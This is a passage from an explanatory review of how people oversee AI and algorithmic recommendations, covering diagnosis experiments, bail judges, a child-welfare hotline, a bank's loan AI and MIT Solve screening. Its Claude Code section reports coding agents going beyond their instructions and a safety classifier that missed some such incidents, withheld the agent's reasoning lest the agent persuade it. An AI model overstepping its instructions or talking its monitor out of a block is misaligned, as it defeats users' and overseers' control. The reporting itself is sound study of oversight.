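Radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations rejected about 70% of wrong diagnoses, and those who saw a single diagnosis without an explanation rejected about 72%. Those with explanations did catch more errors than those who saw the list. An institution's reviewers would show almost the same discernment whether they saw a recommendation alone or one with reasons.

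More than half of the 7.2-point advantage comes from one extra case that GPT-4 got right. When asked to reason step by step, it was right on 16 of the 20 cases instead of 15. The rest comes from reviewers accepting right diagnoses slightly more often. Accepting 92% of 16 right diagnoses gives 14.8 correct answers, and accepting 89% of 15 gives 13.3. The difference is about 7 points of accuracy, which accounts for the whole advantage.

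To address this problem, Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and the explanation were correct, and the step-by-step format still outperformed the single diagnosis (*p* = 0.016). They also looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. Accuracy in those cases was 94.0% with step-by-step explanations, 89.6% with a single diagnosis and 95.8% with the list, and the step-by-step format had no significant advantage. They note that this analysis excludes the cases where the AI's help made the most difference. The percentages are consistent with a set of just eight cases, and such high accuracy suggests that the AI was right on all of them, in which case the comparison can't show whether any format helps people catch the AI's errors.

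Other adjustments also weaken the result. When Spitzer and colleagues allowed for radiologists' experience and skills, the advantage over a single diagnosis was 7.0 points and no longer significant at the usual level (*p* = 0.081). The paper reports the same figures for a comparison with the control group, so one set may be a mistake. Allowing for decision time and the length of the advice and answers reduces the advantage to 2.5 points. That adjustment may be too strict, because a good explanation could work partly by making people spend longer on a case. Length alone can't explain the results, since the list was the longest format and radiologists did worse with it.

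Radiologists accepted correct diagnoses 90.8% of the time when the step-by-step explanation was sound and 94.0% of the time when it contained an error. If they had relied on the steps to judge the diagnosis, the errors should have lowered acceptance. They may have been comparing the diagnosis with their own reading of the scan and paying less attention to the explanation. This result is good for an office that wants correct recommendations accepted, but it gives little support to the idea that the reasoning itself exposed mistakes.

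One case shows how the formats could differ. A 59-year-old woman had an inflamed eye that had been blind for years, a mass behind it and tumours in her liver. The diagnosis was melanoma of the eye that had spread. The step-by-step explanation gave the correct diagnosis and connected it to each finding. It also listed the removal of her eye as "pathological confirmation", although the description said only that surgeons had removed it to relieve her symptoms and obtain tissue for a diagnosis. The list of five put another kind of spreading cancer first and didn't mention melanoma.

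Doctors often consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early, so the poor results from the list are surprising. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete and discourage people from thinking of a sixth. The experiment didn't test this explanation, though it is plausible in the eye case. The AI made its mistakes on different cases in each format, so some of the difference in acceptance may come from the cases rather than the format. In three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was second on the list.

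None of the groups was as accurate as GPT-4 alone. Radiologists who saw a single diagnosis or a step-by-step explanation rejected most of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses, while those who saw the list accepted most of them. All three groups also rejected some correct diagnoses, and radiologists who rejected a wrong diagnosis didn't always find the correct one.

### Why the two studies might differ

Neither study found that professionals caught more of the AI's errors with an explanation than with a bare recommendation. The studies differ on overall accuracy, which a written explanation seemed to lower by 8.1 points for primary care physicians and raise by 7.2 points for radiologists. But the 95% confidence interval for the physicians runs from a loss of 20.7 points to a gain of 4.4, and the interval for the radiologists starts at a gain of 0.3. A gain of two or three points would be compatible with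 both intervals, so chance could explain some or all of the difference.

If the difference is real, the comparison groups may explain it. The physicians without explanations saw a confidence score, which Bansal and colleagues had already found hard to improve on. The radiologists' "single diagnosis" had no such score but came with about 60 words that sometimes gave a brief reason, so their study compared a long explanation with a short one.

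The two experiments also produced their explanations differently. In the physicians' experiment, GPT-4V had to justify another system's predictions, whether or not it would have made the same ones. In the radiologists' experiment, GPT-4 produced both the diagnosis and the reasons, and asking for the reasons changed how often it was right. The physicians all saw predictions from the same classifier, so their experiment could isolate the effect of reading an explanation. The radiologists' experiment is closer to the choice an institution faces when it decides how to prompt a language model, because better prompting may also improve the recommendation. Spitzer and colleagues call their format "chain-of-thought", but in the eye case GPT-4 stated its diagnosis before its reasons, so the reasons could have been a justification of an answer it had already given.

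Some explanations may have been easier to check than others. The radiologists could compare the AI's reasoning with facts in the case descriptions, such as the position of a tumour or how long a patient had been blind. The physicians had only a photograph, and judging whether a border is "irregular" takes much the same skill as making the diagnosis. If explanations help more when they are easier to check, the radiologists should gain more. But they should also have caught more wrong diagnoses with step-by-step explanations than with a single diagnosis, and they didn't. Ease of checking could still explain the difference in accuracy, though the acceptance rates don't support it.

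Whether reviewers judge before or after seeing the advice may also matter. Xu and colleagues report that the physicians resisted wrong advice when they judged first, while the radiologists gave only one diagnosis per case, after seeing whatever advice their group received. Physicians who had already committed themselves may have had less use for an explanation, good or bad. The physicians were also working outside their specialty, while the radiologists were working in theirs, and people need some knowledge of a subject to judge an argument about it.

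Only the last of these differences has much direct evidence, because Xu and colleagues compared people with different levels of training on the same task. The others are still guesses. To test them, researchers could show specialists and generalists the same correct and incorrect AI diagnoses, with and without explanations. They could also vary, separately, whether the screen gives a confidence score and whether doctors make their own judgment before seeing the AI's.

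### How far expertise protects

Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The students were slightly but significantly more likely than the physicians to be deferential (*p* = 0.037). Both groups saw the same kinds of case, so the difficulty of the task can't explain the difference. Xu, the lead author, told Columbia DBMI that an expert can test an explanation against what she knows, whereas for someone less experienced "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence".

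Deferential people were also less accurate before they saw the AI's advice. Among lay people, their accuracy was 65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the others. Xu and colleagues conclude that the people who most need help are the most easily misled. This is probably true to some extent, but their definition of deference makes the pattern look stronger than it is. They count anyone who misjudged both of the photographs the AI got wrong as deferential, even someone who ignored the AI. A person guessing at random would misjudge both a quarter of the time.

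An older experiment shows that experience reduces the influence of wrong advice but does not remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, the least and most experienced radiologists both classified about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20% for the least experienced and about 45% for the most experienced. This was a reading exercise with planted errors, unlike the later trials in real screening programmes.

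Pathologists also moved towards wrong advice in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. Clinicians often care most about whether the percentage is above a threshold, because a genetic test may miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The researchers used a threshold of 25%.

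The AI brought the pathologists' estimates closer to the true figures on average. Yet in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%, a pathologist who had been on the correct side of the threshold crossed to the wrong side along with the AI. Only 29 assessments changed for the better. Someone can cross the threshold without fully accepting the advice. Rosbach and colleagues model the final estimate, *F*, as a weighted average of the pathologist's first estimate, *I*, and the AI's, *A*:

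$$
F = (1-\omega)I + \omega A
$$

If a pathologist first says 20%, the AI says 40% and she gives its figure a weight ω of 0.45, her final estimate is 29%. Although she gave her own judgment slightly more weight than the AI's, she still ends up on the wrong side of 25%. Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the pathologist's first estimate, and more when they limited the pathologists' time.

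The 7% is a share of all assessments, most of which gave the AI no chance to mislead anyone. Suppose the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold for five of the 20 images, and the pathologists were right at first in 80% of their assessments of those images. There would then have been 112 chances to be misled, and the 38 changes would be about a third of them. However, some of those changes might have happened without AI, because pathologists' estimates of tumour cells vary a good deal and no group made the second set of estimates unaided. The lack of an unaided group also affects the estimate of the AI's influence. The AI and the pathologists were looking at the same tissue, so their figures would tend to move together even if nobody had seen the AI's.

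Pathologists who were more experienced, or more confident in their unaided estimates, relied less on the AI. Those who were more confident when they had the AI's help relied on it more. Time pressure didn't make harmful changes more common, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, had already reported the main results from the same 28 people, so the two papers don't independently confirm each other.

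The experiments with these pathologists and the mammography readers show how wrong advice affects experts, but not whether seeing the AI's reasons would have helped them. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested that in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. Hospital clinicians diagnosed patients who were having trouble breathing, with help from AI models, some of which the researchers had deliberately biased. A biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy by about 11 points when it gave only its prediction and by about 9 when it also highlighted parts of the chest X-ray. The highlights could have exposed the bias, but the difference between the two drops was small enough to be chance.

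Expertise and explanations may therefore protect against different kinds of error, or expertise may provide nearly all the protection. An experienced doctor can reject a wrong diagnosis because she knows what the scan shows, whether or not the AI gives a reason. The radiologists' similar rejection rates with and without step-by-step reasoning fit the second possibility better than the idea that experts make good use of explanations. If the second possibility is right, an institution would catch more errors by choosing reviewers who can decide the case themselves than by giving less skilled reviewers better explanations.

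### Teachers correcting an unfair mark

Professionals may also respond to where they think a recommendation came from. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave teachers identical student work with a deliberately wrong mark, which the teachers could revise. The researchers randomly varied whether the mark was too harsh or too lenient, and whether the label attributed it to an AI or a person.

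According to Silicon Canals, the 1,339 participants were teachers in Greek schools. In the version of the exercise it describes, four of the five parts were ticked as correct, so the work deserved eight points, but the mark was five. The screen showed everything a teacher needed to find the mistake.

Goulas and colleagues measured how far the revised mark remained from a fair one. When the original mark was too harsh, this gap was 22% larger if the mark was labelled as AI's rather than another teacher's, according to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. The 22% is relative, so if teachers left an average shortfall of one point after correcting harsh marks labelled as another teacher's, they would have left about 1.2 points after correcting those labelled as AI's.

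Checking the mark took the same effort under either label, so effort can't by itself explain the difference. Teachers who thought an AI was less likely to make mistakes might have seen less need to check, but that should have affected lenient marks too. They might also have felt that overruling a harsh AI needed more justification than overruling a harsh colleague, as the recommendation-as-default account suggests. The experiment didn't establish which explanation, if either, is right. It varied the label and the error but not the explanation given for the mark, so it can't show whether explaining the marks would have reduced the difference.

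A wrongly rejected benefits claim resembles the harsh mark, because the mistake harms the person being judged. If benefits officers respond as the teachers did, they would correct a wrong rejection less fully when it came from software than from a colleague, even if they saw the same payslips.

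## What the records of deployed systems show about overrides

Researchers who run experiments know which recommendations are wrong, because they planted the errors or chose cases with known answers. A benefits office has only a log of which recommendations its officers confirmed and which they changed. Suppose the officers changed 40 of the software's last 1,000 recommendations. That 4% override rate could mean that the software is good, that the officers have stopped thinking, or that changing a recommendation takes more work than it seems worth.

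### What an override rate leaves open

Three made-up offices could all report an override rate of 4%.

| Office | AI errors in 1,000 claims | Overrides | Correct overrides | AI errors that stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate software, careful officers | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Weaker software, officers who override at random | 200 | 40 | 8 | 192 |
| Weaker software, slow procedure for disagreeing | 200 | 40 | 40 | 160 |

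Officers in the third office notice many more errors than they correct, because each override requires a long form and a manager's signature. They override only glaring mistakes, and their log looks exactly like the first office's.

The override rate limits how many of the software's errors reviewers can have caught. If the software is wrong on 20% of claims and officers override 4% of its recommendations, they have caught at most a fifth of its errors, even if every override was right. To calculate this limit, the office needs a separate estimate of how often the software is wrong. It could get one by having experienced staff rework a random sample of claims, including those on which the officer agreed with the software.

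That works when the right answer is somewhere in the file. But many deployed systems forecast what a person will do, so the institution has to wait for the outcome, and it often sees one for only one of the two possible decisions. A court learns whether a defendant it released missed a hearing or was arrested again, but not what a defendant it detained would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the outcome needed to label a decision right or wrong exists only for the people someone selected.

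Selective labels also make harsh overrides look safer than they are. The record can show that a judge was wrong to release someone against a recommendation to detain, but not that a judge was wrong to detain someone against a recommendation to release. Even a randomised trial of bail recommendations has this gap, since nobody sees what the detained defendants would have done if released.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

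De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used a software fault to study a situation they could not ethically have created. Call workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. From August 2016, a statistical model gave them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. If its score for the risk that a child would be placed outside the home reached 18, the screen labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", although a worker could still decline to investigate with a supervisor's approval.

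Workers saw the score and the label, with no explanation. They also had the call and the county's records on the family. For part of the period up to December 2017, faulty database queries fed zeros into the model in place of some recorded values. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far too low or too high.

Workers investigated 66% of the cases that the screen labelled mandatory, so they overrode about a third of these labels even though each override needed approval. They still investigated 57% of the cases where the label was a mistake, meaning that correct data would not have triggered it. The gap between correctly and wrongly labelled cases was somewhat wider than nine points, because the 66% includes the wrongly labelled ones.

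Workers were better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. There was no such clear pattern for scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. This difference is encouraging if leaving a child in danger is the worst mistake, but less so for a family facing an unnecessary investigation.

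A "wrong" score here is one that differs from what the model would have produced with the right data, but even with the right data the model could be mistaken about a child. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore also looked at what happened after investigations. In the same 11 to 15 range, social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families. This supports the call workers' judgment, but the data have selective labels, because no social worker visited the families that call workers screened out.

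The workers may not have noticed the fault, since someone who read the family's records and ignored the score would have produced much the same pattern. The tool does seem to have had some influence, because investigations of the cases that correct data would have labelled mandatory rose from 58% before the model arrived to 71% afterwards. It is hard to explain this rise by the score itself, since workers investigated these high-risk cases at roughly the same rate however low the displayed score was. One guess is that the new tool made workers look more closely at family histories in general.

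De-Arteaga and colleagues point to two things that probably helped. The workers could see the correct records in a separate system, and they had learned to make these decisions before there was a score. It isn't clear that people hired later would do as well.

It is unclear whether an explanation would have helped. If the screen had listed the model's inputs, a worker might have noticed a zero listed for a family with a long history at the agency. Or, as De-Arteaga and colleagues also suggest, she might have trusted the list and never opened the records. The hotline does show that reviewers can resist some wrong scores without seeing any reasons, if they have the evidence and know how to read it.

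### Bail judges who override

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges who saw far more of the basis for a recommendation. They set bail in a large mid-Atlantic city, using a version of a risk tool that the city introduced in 2016 and dropped in early 2020. For each defendant, they received a report with a recommendation and two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The report also listed every factor behind the scores, such as age at first arrest and number of earlier convictions. The judges were trained in how the points added up and could recalculate the scores themselves.

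Judges could override the tool without anyone's approval. They did so often, for defendants rated low-risk as well as those rated high-risk. To find out whether these overrides were right, Angelova and colleagues had to deal with selective labels.

Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and an algorithm that also had to release 70 would release 60 of the same people. Eight of those 60 miss court or get arrested, as do three of the ten whom only the judge released, so her misconduct rate is 11 out of 70, or 15.7%. The algorithm would have replaced those ten with ten people she detained, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. The algorithm's rate would be 11.4% if none of them had missed court or been arrested and 25.7% if all of them had, so the judge could be better or worse than the algorithm. Under assumptions this extreme, Angelova and colleagues could have estimated that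 anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges underperform the algorithm.

They could narrow this down because the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random. The defendants one judge detained therefore resemble people whom a more lenient judge released. By comparing judges of differing leniency, the researchers estimated how much misconduct there would be if a judge released everyone at or below a given risk score. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so the comparison measures whom a judge chooses to release and doesn't penalize her for being more lenient than the tool's designers.

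On average, judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have had less misconduct if they had chosen their overrides at random. These figures measure each judge's overrides as a whole, so a judge who did worse than the algorithm may still have made many good overrides that her bad ones outweighed.

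The comparison assumes that judges should care only about misconduct before trial, as the law in this city requires. A judge who quietly weighs a defendant's job or children would look unskilled by this measure when she in fact has a different aim. Angelova and colleagues got similar results with several definitions of misconduct and within different groups of defendants, so differences in aims are less likely to explain the whole pattern. Their estimates also depend on extrapolating beyond what any judge did, although other ways of extrapolating gave similar results.

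The good and bad judges overrode the tool at about the same rate, at similar risk scores, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics, so override rates alone would not have distinguished them. Ordering all judges to override less would have reduced the useful overrides along with the harmful ones.

The difference seems to lie in information that the tool didn't have. Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted each judge's decisions from the facts available to the tool. The better judges outperformed their own models, so they must have been adding something useful, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, and the weaker judges gave far more to demographic factors such as race. After hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent offence while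 on release, the weaker judges also detained more low-risk people, with no detectable benefit.

This fits the private-information account, though private information made most judges' decisions worse. It also limits what one can expect from showing reviewers the basis for a recommendation, because all of these judges could see exactly which facts the tool had used, and most still overrode it badly. No group of judges worked without the list, so they might have done even worse without it.

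Override rates can also rise or fall without much change in results, as they did for the judges facing re-election in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*.

### When disagreeing takes more work

A procedure can also lower the override rate. The UK Home Office uses a tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), that recommends people for immigration decisions or enforcement. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* (October 2024) draws on documents the campaign group obtained after a year of freedom of information requests. The training materials mention recommendations on deportations, bail conditions and cases in the scheme for European Union citizens living in the UK.

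According to Privacy International, officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

The Home Office gave a different account to the ICO, the UK's information regulator. It said that IPIC only makes recommendations, that there are no targets for accepting or rejecting them, and that staff are encouraged to reject those they think inappropriate. Both accounts could be true, because an institution can sincerely encourage disagreement and still make it the slower option. Representatives of people in immigration cases say, in a statement that Privacy International published with a later complaint to the ICO, that officials sometimes accept recommendations without recording any reasons. This is consistent with the rule as described, and without recorded reasons an auditor couldn't tell a considered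 acceptance from a reflexive one.

A small extension of the earlier arithmetic on checking shows how much a form can matter. Suppose the benefits officer has read the file and puts the chance that the recommendation is wrong at *r*. A wrong decision does harm *L*, which she again values at 30 minutes of her own work, and justifying a rejection takes her *c* minutes. Accepting costs her *rL* on average and rejecting costs (1 − *r*)*L* + *c*, so she rejects only if

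$$
r > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{c}{2L}
$$

With no form, she rejects whenever she thinks the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. With a 10-minute form, she has to be at least two-thirds sure that it is wrong, and with a 20-minute form, 83% sure. With a 30-minute form, she has nothing to gain by rejecting, even if she is certain. The form takes just as long when she is right, whereas the penalty in McLaughlin and Spiess's model applied only when a reviewer departed from the recommendation and was wrong.

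Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, makes a similar argument about public agencies under pressure to save time. He thinks people's ability to detect errors erodes when questioning a system takes more effort than checking seems to be worth, and that a right to override has to be usable in practice. If he is correct, officers who had stopped looking for errors wouldn't necessarily start again when the office abolished the form.

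The form also discourages weak overrides, though, and most of the bail judges would have done better with fewer of those. A procedural hurdle doesn't always stop people from disagreeing, either. Hotline workers in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's approval to depart from the mandatory labels, and they still did so in a third of cases. It may be reasonable to require a short note of reasons for an override, but the office can't then treat a low override rate as evidence that its software is accurate.

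In Poland's system for profiling the unemployed, introduced in 2014, the rules themselves made it hard to change the profile a person was given, according to the German internet research institute HIIG. An algorithm turned people's answers to a computer-based interview into a score that put them in one of three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. HIIG gives the split as 2% in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, found that the tool shut many unemployed people out of support programmes and left them without a right of appeal.

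AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, which covers the government's plan to scrap the profiling system, cites an official evaluation in which 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% said it should change. These opinions are about the system as a whole and don't show how many profiles were wrong, but they are a good reason not to assume that clerks agreed with the profiles they left unchanged.

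### Loan officers who can't override

At one large German bank the override rate is zero because the rules allow no overrides. Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025), in *‘Let Me Explain’*, followed the bank's loan consultants from January 2019 to January 2025, with about 31 days of observation and interviews with 55 consultants and 15 customers. Consultants used to decide on loans themselves and could, for instance, approve a borderline case at a higher interest rate. In 2017 management handed these decisions to an AI system. A consultant now enters the customer's details and reads the result.

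This means the system makes the decision, although a customer might not realise it. The consultant still has to deliver the decision and justify it. When the AI rejects an application, it gives the consultant a page of bullet points with its reasons, but the consultant can't act on them.

Consultants often found the reasons baffling. One described an applicant with an above-average income and no debts whom the system turned down for an "unstable financial situation". The AI may still have been right, since it may have picked up a real pattern that consultants miss. Mayer and colleagues studied how people handled the decisions and didn't test whether the decisions were right. The bank would struggle to find out, because consultants can't approve applicants the system rejects, even occasionally, so it never sees whether any of them would have repaid.

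The consultants mostly hid the page of reasons from customers. They kept the screen turned away and gave their own explanations, such as a new income threshold or a bad credit history. One said it was convenient to blame inflation or the currency market, and asked, "How should the customer know?" They feared that customers would see no point in a consultant who only read out a computer's decision.

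Mayer and colleagues watched a consultant tell a customer that his credit history was the problem. When the customer said he had no outstanding debts, the consultant insisted there must be an entry he didn't know about, and the customer gave up. If the real reason was a wrong income figure, the customer was the person best placed to spot it, but he never got the chance. An explanation can't help anyone catch an error if it reaches only someone who can't correct the error and has a motive to conceal it.

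The consultants had little reason to change. Most customers apply for a loan once or a few times over several years and don't feel qualified to argue. Some dissatisfied customers went to another bank. Mayer and colleagues contrast the consultants with seed sorters at a biotechnology company, who also had to present an AI's choices. The sorters also hid the AI's output at first, but their clients were colleagues who kept coming back with questions, and over time the sorters began to use the output in those conversations.

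Lenders can use AI recommendations and still leave the decision to a person. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied an online lender to small businesses whose loan officers decide after seeing an AI's recommendation. The officers added more to profits, beyond what the recommendations achieved, when decisions drew on soft information, which is hard to reduce to figures, and less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's. The better bail judges also benefited from soft information, but the German bank can't use it this way because it removed the person's discretion.

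### Coding agents and the approve button

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. Many coding agents ask for permission before running a command that could do damage. The user sees the proposed command and decides whether it runs, so the agent is advisory at that step. Someone working on a large project may answer dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day.

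Anthropic has published two figures for how often users of its agent Claude Code approve permission prompts. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives 93%, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives 97%. The rise could mean that the agent's commands had improved, that users had become less attentive, or that different commands were triggering the prompts.

Anthropic suspects that many users approve commands by reflex, though it accepts that most of the commands are probably safe and routine. Its suspicion is reasonable, even though it has a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without interruption. But the approval rate alone can't confirm it. If one command in 500 is dangerous, users who reject 3% of commands might be stopping every dangerous one or none.

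Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they are not passive in general. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, arrives before the work starts and is easy to compare with what the user wanted, whereas commands are numerous, often cryptic, and interrupt work already under way. The difference in how users respond roughly fits the explanation that people check more when checking takes less effort. However, people may reject a plan because they have changed their minds or prefer another approach, so the 39% can't be read as a rate of errors caught.

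On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team subscriptions, so the agent no longer asks the user to approve each command. Enterprise customers still had to opt in. The check allows commands it classifies as safe and blocks those it classifies as risky. If it blocks three in a row, or 20 in a session, the tool goes back to asking the user. For most commands, the agent therefore now decides rather than advises, and a second AI, not the user, reviews them.

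Anthropic decided not to show that second AI the agent's reasoning, because the agent might "talk the classifier into making a bad call". The second AI receives the user's requests and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's messages. When Anthropic added those messages and the output of the agent's tools, the second AI was worse at catching cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. The test used only 52 real incidents and couldn't separate the effect of the messages from that of the tool output. Still, the result is consistent with Lukassen and colleagues' experiment, in which language models were worse at recognising unreliable forecasts when they also read a narrative about them.

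The check did not see the agent's reasoning, which could have misled it, but it still missed 17% of those incidents, or about nine. Usually it had identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic says the check is a clear improvement for people who would otherwise have let the agent run unchecked, but arguably a step backwards for those who had been reading every command carefully.

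## Field experiments that randomise the AI's role

The benefits office could learn more from its log if it hid the software's recommendation on a random half of its claims and compared the officers' decisions on the two halves. It could also randomly choose which recommendations come with the payslips. The officers would be doing their real job, and the software would be making its ordinary mistakes instead of planted ones. But the office would have no list of correct answers, so it would need another way to tell good decisions from bad.

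Only the first of the trials below varied the AI's reasons separately from its recommendation. The others varied whether people had the AI's help at all, or how many people looked at each case, so they are better evidence on the choice between AI that advises and AI that decides than on the effect of showing reviewers the AI's reasoning.

### Screening applications at MIT Solve

MIT Solve runs competitions for ventures that use technology to tackle social problems. Its staff screen out roughly half of the applications before outside judges read the rest. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues had 228 people screen 48 applications drawn at random from the 531 submitted to a 2024 challenge on health equity. Of the screeners, 72 were MIT Solve staff, reviewers or affiliates, and the other 156 were students or recent graduates.

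All reviewers could read the full application. Each worked under two of three conditions: no recommendation, GPT-4's pass-or-fail verdict on each of five criteria, or those verdicts plus a rationale of about 200 words. Together they made 3,002 decisions. GPT-4 had produced its verdicts and rationales in advance, and the verdicts were the same with and without the rationale. This makes the experiment a cleaner test of the rationale than the radiology experiment, where asking for step-by-step reasons also changed the diagnoses.

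The researchers had told GPT-4 to reject any application that didn't clearly meet the criterion, and it recommended advancing only 20 of the 48 (42%). Human screeners advanced 68% without AI help, 62% when they saw only its recommendation, and 57% when they also saw its rationale.

The table shows the share of decisions that matched GPT-4's recommendation. Three of the criteria were largely factual, such as whether the venture had a working prototype. The other two were matters of judgment, mainly whether the application was good enough to be worth a judge's time.

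| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI | Recommendation only | With rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance (20 applications) | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on a factual criterion (11) | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on a matter of judgment (17) | 24% | 44% | 56% |
| All 48 | 54% | 73% | 75% |

Most of the AI's influence came from the recommendation alone. Adding the rationale raised agreement by only two points overall, and had no detectable effect when GPT-4 recommended advancing an application or rejecting it on a factual criterion. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on a matter of judgment, the rationale raised agreement by about 12 points (*p* = 0.006). A screener can check for herself whether a prototype exists, but she has much less to check against when GPT-4 rejects an application as not good enough, so a fluent argument can sway her more easily.

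Recommendations to reject swayed the experts about as much as the students. When GPT-4 recommended advancing an application, the rationale swayed the students but had no clear effect on the experts. Their expertise was in MIT Solve's process, and they may not have known much about health care, so the result doesn't contradict the evidence that experienced doctors are better at resisting wrong diagnoses.

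#### Whether the decisions improved

Agreement with GPT-4 is good only if GPT-4 was right. To check this, Lane and colleagues had MIT Solve judges rate the applications for innovativeness, feasibility, impact and fit with the challenge. Good screeners should advance the applications that the judges rate highly and reject the others, so the gap between the average ratings of advanced and rejected applications is a measure of screening quality.

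The gap for innovativeness was 0.15 points with no AI, 0.37 with the bare recommendation and 0.31 with the rationale. For feasibility, the three figures were 0.26, 0.42 and 0.44. Both kinds of AI help therefore improved on unaided screening. The 2024 paper claims that the bare recommendation also beat the rationale, but its figures don't establish that. The differences between the two are small compared with their margins of error, and the rationale did slightly better on feasibility.

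The reported results changed as the researchers revised the work. The conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), reports that both AI groups outperformed unaided screeners, with no further gain from the rationale. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes a later version in which bare recommendations "improve decision quality, whereas narrative explanations do not". The two versions differ on whether people with the rationale did better than people with no AI. They may have measured quality differently, for example by comparing average ratings in one and counting wrongly rejected applications in the other. In both versions, adding the rationale made people follow the recommendation more but didn't improve their decisions, which is the finding that matters most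 to an institution that already has a recommendation to show.

An average like this could hide a loss of good overrides. In ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, gives override rates for applications that GPT-4 recommended rejecting but the judges rated highly. Screeners who saw only the recommendation overrode it 80% of the time, compared with 40% for those who also saw the rationale.

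The fall in overrides of wrong rejections, from 80% with the bare recommendation to 40% with the rationale, is the most worrying result in the study, but it probably comes from very few applications. Across all 28 of GPT-4's rejections, screeners overrode 40% with the bare recommendation and 35% with the rationale. For the overall drop to be only five points, either about four of the 28 rejections were wrong or the rationale made screeners override more of the others. About 21 people in each group screened each application, so four applications would provide a fair number of decisions but only four rationales. One or two unusually persuasive rationales could account for much of the effect.

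If the figures are correct, they are worse than the persuasion account predicts, because nearly all the extra agreement with the AI's rejections came from the wrong ones. One possible reason is that screeners already accepted most of the sound rejections, so the rationale could increase agreement with those less. Another is that a language model can easily make an unusual idea sound weak. Consistent with this, the 2025 version reports signs that rationales led people to reject unconventional applications with high potential.

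The harm was mostly in wrong rejections because the rationale influenced screeners almost entirely when GPT-4 recommended rejecting an application. When it recommended advancing one, unaided screeners already agreed 78% of the time, so the rationale could change little. Judges in this competition never read rejected applications, so nobody sees wrong rejections again. But an increase in wrong rejections isn't by itself a sign of poorer judgment. Screeners who advance fewer applications will tend to reject more good ones as well as more bad ones, so a full account needs both counts.

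#### Why the rationale had this effect

According to the passages Wright quotes, the researchers think the rationales replaced people's own checking with persuasive text. The timing of the decisions fits this. The screen had a countdown of two and a half minutes for each application, and people took about as long with the rationales as without them. If each of the five rationales ran to 200 words, reading them all would have taken about four minutes. Any time people spent on them must mostly have come out of the time for reading the application. An officer without a countdown might read both the application and the rationales.

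The evidence from mouse clicks is weaker. Lane and colleagues report that people who clicked more were more likely to override GPT-4's factual rejections, especially when they had the rationale. But their table shows that in all three groups, people who clicked more were more likely to reject these applications, as GPT-4 advised. The link was weaker in the group with the rationale. Clicking was also not randomised, and people may click more because they already have doubts.

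Two features of the study limit how well it represents real screening. MIT Solve normally has two people screen each application, whereas here about 62 did, many of them undergraduates earning course credit. The applications were real, but no screener can have felt that an applicant's fate depended on her alone. The judges' ratings are also only opinions, and don't show which ventures went on to improve anyone's health. This matters less for a first screening, because the screener's task is partly to predict whether a judge will find the application worth reading. But if GPT-4 and the judges both preferred conventional proposals, the study would count that preference as quality.

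### Bail in Dane County

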